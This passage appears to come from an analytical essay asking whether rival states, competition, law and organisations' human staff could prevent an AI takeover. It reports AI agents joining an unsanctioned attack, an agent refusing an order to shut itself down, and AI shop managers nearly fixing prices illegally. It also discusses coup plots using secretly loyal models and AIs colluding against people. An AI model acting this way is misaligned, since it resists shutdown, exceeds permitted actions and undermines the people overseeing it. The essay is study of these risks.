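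The result is weaker evidence against the corporation argument than it first appears. The eight cases were chosen by the editors and are not a random sample of history, and the chapter on China is by Hui, whose account of Qin is one of the most striking. The book also uses a weaker standard than takeover. A state counts as another's hegemon if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy, and a system counts as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. By this standard the Roman Empire dominated its system, even though it bordered the powerful Parthian Empire.

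Scholars still disagree about balance-of-power theory. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on it and concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) that the evidence rules out its stronger versions, though there is a case for a weak one. Waltz had expected other states to balance against the United States after the Cold War, but no group of great powers formed a military alliance against it in the next two decades. Stephen Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

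Even where balancing worked, it sometimes needed help from outside. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that the European balance lasted because powers at the edge of Europe or beyond it, such as Russia and later the United States, kept joining the fight against whichever state was winning. A ruler who conquered one region also still faced resistance from others, and nobody before about 1500 could have conquered the world, because every ruler was unaware of large parts of it. If an agent sought control of the whole planet today, there would be no outside powers to join its opponents.

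Premise 4, that no company or state has taken over the world, is still true. But balancing by rivals explains less of this than people usually think, and distance, which would do little to hold back a computer program, explains more.

### Competition and the state

Companies, unlike states, have governments above them. Standard Oil shows how competitors and a government can both restrain a dominant firm. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's company and its partners refined around 90% of American oil. It bought out competitors and used its size to get secret discounts from the railways, which made it very hard to challenge.

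Competition eventually weakened Standard Oil. New oil fields opened in Texas and elsewhere, companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up around them, and Standard's share of refining fell to roughly 64% by 1911. The federal government had sued it in 1906 under the Sherman Act, a law against monopolies passed in 1890. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. Rockefeller owned shares in all of them and grew richer as their prices rose. The break-up ended one company's control of an industry, but it came twenty-one years after the law passed and nearly five years after the case began.

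An authoritarian government can act faster against a company. Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay, planned an initial public offering of about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020, which would have been the largest in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech that accused Chinese banks of behaving like pawnshops and criticised financial regulators. The regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was due to start. Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months. The government made Ant restructure. In 2023 Ma gave up control of the company, and regulators later fined it about $1 billion.

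Ant had about a billion users and some of the best engineers in China, but it could not resist the government, which controlled the stock exchanges, the banks and the police. Ant had no comparable way to hurt the government. The regulators did have reasons besides Ma's speech, since Ant arranged an enormous volume of loans but kept very few of them on its own books. But the same power would also let a state break a company for bad reasons.

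A dispute in early 2026 between the American government and Anthropic shows that these checks also apply to companies that build AI. Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department, which wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk to the military. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same night. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

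Each check worked as the theory predicts. The government could threaten the company's business within days, a competitor was ready to replace the company, and a court restrained the government. But the government wanted fewer limits on how it could use the AI, and the competitor made it easier for the government to do without a supplier that insisted on them. Power over an AI company therefore does not always lead to more control over its AI. Whether states and competitors protect against a takeover depends on what they want, as well as on whether they are strong enough to get it.

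### Hanson's lawful capitalism and LeCun's laws

In his Quillette article, Hanson called the most likely future of AI "lawful capitalism". He expected many organisations to supply many AI systems, with the best system in each field facing competitors of similar ability. The lawsuits and lost customers that restrain firms now would then give suppliers a reason to train their AI systems to be civil and obey the law, much as they train their staff.

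Rival companies and states seem able to check most of the harm AI is likely to do. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can lose customers and lawsuits. But liability weakens as the harm gets larger, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and after a successful takeover there would be no court left to sue it in. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a system that has a one in a thousand chance each year of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

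To address this problem, Hanson proposed in 2023 that AI developers should have to carry insurance and pay extra damages for smaller accidents, with the amount rising the more an accident resembled the start of a runaway system. That would give developers and insurers a reason to care about near misses. But the proposal depends on near misses happening and coming to light, and on a legislature passing the law first.

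Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, compares AI with people more than with firms. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, he said that designing objectives that serve the common good is nothing new, because people have been writing laws for millennia. According to CoinGeek, he told the *Financial Times* that engineers could give AI a "moral character", which would govern it as laws and morality govern people.

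He also thinks people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He points out that the smartest person in a company is often not the boss, and that the urge to rule varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects AI to become more intelligent than people in every field, but writes that "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member."

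LeCun's observation about companies is true, but he compares laws with AI objectives, which work differently. Laws use the threat of punishment to restrain agents that already have their own goals, whereas an objective is supposed to determine what an AI system's goals are. If engineers can reliably build AI systems that don't seek power, they have little need to threaten them. Otherwise, laws have to restrain systems that may try to evade them, and LeCun's argument from good design no longer applies. His forecast that AI will be safe therefore largely assumes that engineers will solve the alignment problem.

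A critic in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, on the EA Forum, objects that many people hurt others in spite of the law, and that many governments have awful laws. The objection is a little hasty, since laws can work well without perfect obedience. Countries survive burglary because the police catch some burglars and each burglary does limited damage. But a law against takeover would have to work every time. If a thousand independent systems each had a 0.1% chance a year of attempting a takeover, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be about 63%. Most attempts might fail, but legal systems are designed to discourage and punish crimes, not to ensure that a crime never succeeds.

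Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun has also compared the future safety of AI with that of aircraft, and that he expects engineers to make AI systems safe through built-in guardrails. Aircraft are extremely safe partly because regulators and engineers studied a century of crashes. That method works if investigators survive the first serious accidents and remain in charge.

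Both arguments assume that AI will remain subject to the law, as companies mostly are. Courts can punish a company because it has property they can seize and managers they can imprison, and because the police are stronger than its guards. An AI system may have no property and cannot go to prison. A judge could order its owner to switch it off, which would work if the system ran only on the owner's machines but would have little effect on copies that had reached computers nobody knew about.

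### Deterrence and rough parity

Rory Svarc, a critic of the case for AI catastrophe, points out that states often have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy one another. In a reply to their critics, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point but argue that peace between states depends partly on deterrence. Deterrence requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power, so humanity might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. The philosophers add that their argument covers thousands of years, and that states themselves might cause an extinction-level disaster in that time.

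Rivals of unequal size can check each other if they have a similar ability to do harm. North Korea's nuclear weapons, for example, protect it from far richer enemies. People could deter an AI in the same way as long as it needed power stations and chip factories that they could shut down or destroy. The threat would fail if the AI could do without those things, disable people's weapons before using its own, or hide well enough that nobody knew what to hit.

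One way an AI might escape parity is by improving quickly. Qin's neighbours had more than a century to respond to it, but if one AI project improved its system much faster than the others, its rivals might fall far behind before they noticed. Arbital adds that people who expect to meet again have reason to cooperate because they care how they will be treated later, whereas an agent able to dismantle everyone else has no such reason.

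LeCun's confidence that society will adapt depends on society having time to do so. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a LessWrong post about one of his online debates, says he seems to rule out even a takeoff (a rapid rise in AI abilities) that lasts months. The writer puts the chance of one at more than 10%. Hanson admits that foom would defeat his argument, so he and his critics disagree mostly about how likely one system is to get far ahead of the rest. Several leading AI companies have stayed fairly close to one another in recent years, which supports him, but a system that could speed up its own development might change that.

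### Whether AIs would check each other

If many AI systems of similar ability exist, those aligned with people's goals might restrain those that are not. Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model in which each superintelligent AI has a 70% chance of being aligned (the figure is invented). If one AI ends up in control, humanity has a 70% chance of doing well and a 30% chance of losing everything. If there are many AIs, about 70% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might secure about 70% of the world's resources for people. Most people would much prefer a guaranteed 70% share to a 30% risk of losing everything.

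The model depends heavily on the AIs bargaining, as its creators acknowledge. If the AIs fought half the time, and humanity survived only 30% of the fights, its chance of survival would be 65%, slightly worse than with a single AI. Misaligned AIs might also be stronger than aligned ones, if making an AI safe meant giving up some of its ability. The model also treats each AI's alignment as independent of the rest. If every developer used similar training methods and those methods failed, nearly all the AIs would be misaligned, and humanity would face something like the original 70% gamble even with many AIs.

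Rivals can also cooperate against a weaker party while still competing with one another. In the eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves partly by dividing Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, to which they invited no African rulers. In 1900 Russian and Japanese troops fought on the same side in China, four years before their countries went to war with each other. The balance of power restrained these states from conquering one another, but it did not protect those too weak to be part of it. If AI systems became the great powers, they could cooperate against people in the same way.

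Yudkowsky expects this kind of outcome from superintelligences because he thinks they could make agreements that people could not join. For instance, each could inspect another's program to verify that it would keep its word. People cannot read one another's minds and are unlikely to understand a superintelligence's program. Hanson doubts that AIs would naturally form a coalition against us. He expects different firms to build them to serve different customers, so they may have more in common with their own users than with a competitor's AI.

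Rival companies sometimes collude against their customers by fixing prices, and software can learn to do the same. In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and, if a rival cut its price, to punish it and then gradually return to the higher price. They needed a very large number of rounds to learn this, and they were cooperating to raise prices, not to gain power. But nobody had told them to collude, and they could not send each other messages.

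METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack. All the agents belonged to one developer, so the incident is poor evidence about how the AIs of competing companies would treat one another. It does suggest that having many agents does not guarantee that enough of them will object.

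People may still gain something from divisions among AIs, as local rulers did from divisions among European powers. A losing AI faction might want human allies, who could offer it computers, legal rights or information. But human help would become less valuable as the AIs became more capable. The people of Tlaxcala were indispensable to Cortés in the defeat of the Aztecs in 1521, but the Spanish never needed them as much again. They received privileges from the Spanish crown for their services and remained its subjects for three hundred years.

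## Organisations whose members are replaced by AI

A company that replaces its staff with AI keeps its name, property and legal rights, but many of the limits on companies and states have come from the people inside them. So anyone who expects AI to behave as organisations have in the past has to ask how organisations will behave once they consist mostly of AI.

### Which limits would go

Replacing staff with AI could make an organisation less or more likely to refuse bad orders. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third man in line carried out the order. The refusals did not save the prosecutor, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new one, and he resigned the following August. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar,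 2025) cites this episode as an example of how people's reluctance to follow bad orders has checked power. Leaders have to earn people's loyalty, but they could order engineers to build loyalty into an AI workforce. Engineers could also train a model to refuse bad orders. Every copy might then refuse, so a leader could not get the order carried out by asking the next in line, as Nixon did.

The staff's self-interest would no longer limit the company, because AI workers would not be risking their own lives. The owners and senior managers would still want to live, but there are far fewer of them, and they could more easily protect themselves from any harm the company did to everyone else.

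Organisations also need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Physical work will probably need people for longer than office work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production might cut this to less than $1, but they accept that the technology must improve a lot before robots can match people. A government with robot soldiers would not have to fear that its army would change sides, as Romania's did in 1989. If it lived on taxes from AI companies, it would also lose less by impoverishing its citizens.

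An organisation of AI systems could decide faster than one made of people, but by Amdahl's law any step that still needed a person's approval would soon cause most of the delay. It could also make as many copies of its staff as its supply of chips allowed.

An organisation that automated would still have rivals, because they could automate too. But competition gives every organisation a strong reason to do so, since a company that kept its staff on principle might lose customers to one that did not. The rivalry that has helped to stop any single organisation from dominating could therefore push all of them to replace the people who restrained them.

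### A battery company without people

Scott Alexander imagined where this might lead in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The company ultimately exists so that a mother can buy a car and drive her child to soccer practice.

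The company then replaces the inventor with a program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a more capable program. Each change raises profits, so each looks like a good decision. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company starts selling batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines and building factories even if nobody wanted what it made.

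Alexander doubted the last step himself. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve somebody's wants. Tracing ownership back through all the funds should also eventually lead to human shareholders. He thought the chain might still fail by accident if it was long and each company slightly misunderstood what the previous one needed. As an invented example, if each of a hundred layers kept 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would survive.

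One reader objected that nobody can replace the consumer. Even if AI made most people's work worthless, a few million very rich owners would remain, and the economy would serve them. This is a good objection to the idea of a pointless economy, but it gives little reassurance to everyone else.

Alexander's argument about the law seems stronger to me. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that cost them money, but the people who run them have some scruples. A company run by AI would have only the scruples its designers managed to program into it. Making it obey the spirit of the law would be the same problem as giving an AI the right goals. Hanson and others hope the laws that restrain companies will also restrain AI, but in Alexander's scenario those laws stop working well even on companies unless somebody has already solved the alignment problem.

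He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone had built a whole economy around AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the worry from companies to society as a whole. They argue that people steer economies, cultures and states partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot function without human labour and thought. They think this unintended influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

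In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. If companies replaced their workers, households would have less to spend, and producers would have less reason to make what households want. Governments tax wages and regulate working conditions but put few equivalent costs on AI, which makes it easier to replace people. If young people expect a job to disappear, fewer will train for it, which will give employers even more reason to automate it.

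The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs have always needed people to carry them, so those that ruined their believers tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a belief alive whatever it did to people. The evidence is thin so far. The main example is Sydney, a moody personality that Microsoft's chatbot showed in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney online that it entered the training data of later models, which can easily imitate it. It has done little harm.

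States need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its people with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Such states already exist, and they do not all treat people badly. People who lose their economic leverage can still live well, but only for as long as their rulers want them to. Qatar and Kuwait hardly need their citizens' taxes but give them free health care and well-paid government jobs. They are much less generous to the migrant workers who make up most of their populations. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, though it had been one for decades beforehand.

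Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first does not by itself lead to the second. If the economy grew a hundredfold while households' share of it fell from 60% to 1%, households would still have about two thirds more than today. They could become poor only if the things they needed got much more expensive, which might happen if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

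The outcome could occur even if no AI system had bad goals or plotted against anyone. Each could do exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The assumption matters more if the process is gradual, because a financial crash or a political backlash could stop it halfway. Kulveit and colleagues reply to the more general hope that people would notice the process and stop it. They argue that anyone who holds back will lose ground to those who do not, and that companies made rich by AI will spend money on changing the law and public opinion.

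### A few people with a loyal workforce

Davidson and colleagues worry instead about people who set out to seize power. A plotter today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. The danger Davidson and colleagues describe begins when AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, hacking and planning, and can do physical work through robots. They expect such AI to help plotters in three ways.

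An institution could openly make its AI loyal to its leader. In one scenario, an army buys robots under the threat of war and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots might then be given illegal orders, and they would follow them.

The chief executive of an AI company could also tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until an army bought a system that had passed all the army's tests. Davidson and colleagues think this would be very hard to do unnoticed today, because people would have to do a lot of technical work.

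Alternatively, a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else has. One cited estimate is that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 to perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Matching the brain's efficiency is also a large assumption.

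After a successful coup, the new ruler could also use AI to replace his closest allies, who are usually the greatest threat to a dictator. The AI systems could then keep pursuing his goals after he died.

Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. They also want AI companies to train their models to refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Human armies already have many members who might refuse orders, and these measures would deliberately recreate that safeguard. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could abolish some of the measures on the way to power.

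### The fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focuses on how such an organisation would work. He imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of it would replace all 30,000 middle managers, and the central system would learn whatever each copy learned. Google could also copy its best engineer, or a team that worked well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

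Patel discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the best companies haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market, if they are much better run than the rest. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. An automated company could clone itself, so competition between companies might work much more like natural selection, with the most successful designs spreading quickly.

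Patel doesn't think one company would inevitably take over the whole economy. A very large firm plans most of its activity internally, and it can lose touch with what people want without customers and competitors to prove its plans wrong. He says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

He expects managers and staff to stop pursuing conflicting goals, since they would all be copies of the same AI. But he expects a worse conflict between the AI chief executive, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. If the chief executive's goals differed slightly from theirs, they might never find out.

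### Who would be in control

These arguments lead to different winners, although people often discuss them as one danger.

| Who ends up in control | How it could happen | What might still check them |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | AI replaces the staff and does what shareholders want | Courts, taxes and voters |
| A ruler or a small group | AI replaces soldiers and officials and obeys a few people | Other states, if they are strong enough |
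| The organisation itself | Nobody really decides, and every system pursues the firm's profit or the state's survival | Laws, if the systems follow them |
| AI systems | They pursue goals of their own under the organisation's name | People who notice in time and can switch them off |

Only rulers and AI systems could carry out a takeover in the sense used here. Gradual disempowerment might happen without any agent directing it, but it could leave people just as powerless and be just as hard to reverse.

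One outcome can also lead to another. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might use AI that only seemed loyal to stage a coup, and then lose power to it. Patel's shareholders could lose control to their chief executive without any crisis.

### Shops that AI runs

Some companies have started testing how well AI can run a business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. The shop lost money at first. Staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Newer models, better tools and a rule that the model must research prices before quoting them nearly eliminated loss-making weeks.

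Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss called Seymour Cash. The boss rejected over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its boss. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until a member of staff told them it was illegal. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which is a bad sign for a company that replaces all its managers with copies of one model.

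In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco. It signed a lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna orders the stock, sets the prices and manages the human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same to run. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to about $57,500, which would leave almost nothing for wages and stock. Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills separately, which would make the real loss larger.

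Luna, an AI store manager, was kind to its staff and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Andon Labs has also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

An AI agent called Mona runs the company's café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

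Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to advertise Andon Labs. The founders say they want to measure what AI can do, and a failing shop does show that. But the experiments reveal little about an organisation without people, because people still support everything the agents do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that Andon Labs employs the San Francisco shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

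Lichtenberg's colleagues at *Fortune* also tested an Andon agent by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. When one journalist told it to shut itself down and hand over to a person, it refused. The refusal is weak evidence of any wish to survive, since an agent that any customer could switch off would be useless.

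More worryingly, Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, says that more ruthless models made more profit in the company's tests, according to etailment. If that is also true of real businesses, competition will favour AI managers less kind than Luna.

Larger groups of agents have organised themselves better than these shops suggest, as when about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack that METR investigated. Those agents were good at hacking, which, unlike running a shop, requires no physical premises.

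### Why it might not happen

Sceptics can point out that few companies are close to running without people. Lichtenberg reports that even Petersson, whose company builds such systems, thinks AI will be able to run something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. The losses at his own shop suggest these guesses are optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations adapt much more slowly than technology improves.

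But the organisations most capable of seizing power could change much faster than the average shop. Anthropic, for example, already rates Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research, under human supervision.

People also keep their shares and their votes. Shareholders can dismiss a board that lets an AI run their company badly, and voters can elect a government that taxes AI or breaks up the companies that own it. This is a strong reply to the claim that automation by itself means losing control. But the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of the shares, so ownership would protect them far better than everyone else. Voting works only because officials and soldiers stop obeying a president who has lost an election, and Davidson and colleagues warn that AI officials and soldiers might keep obeying him.

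The law can require human decision-makers, and sometimes it already does. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person. Such rules ensure that there is someone a court can punish, but they do less to keep that person in control. A manager who had to approve a thousand AI decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each, and would probably approve nearly all of them. Limiting the number of decisions per person by law would work better, but it would make companies slower, and they would complain that foreign competitors had no such limit.

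### Signs that people matter less

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have. For the economy, they would track the share of income that goes to workers and, separately, the share that goes to AI. They would also track how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely read and watched material is made mainly by people.

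The workers' share of income is the easiest indicator to follow, because statisticians already publish it. A lasting fall far below the 60% or so that American workers have received for a century would be strong evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' account. A small fall would be much weaker evidence, since powerful companies can also push wages down without AI. The share might also fall too late to serve as a warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

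Strikes would be a more direct test. If most of a company's staff stayed at home and it kept serving its customers for months, it would no longer depend on them the way OpenAI depended on its employees in 2023. For a government, one could look at the share of revenue that comes from taxing people's work, and at how many people would have to cooperate before its weapons could fire on a crowd. Armed forces keep much of that secret, so outsiders might not learn that the number had fallen close to zero until someone ordered the weapons to be fired.
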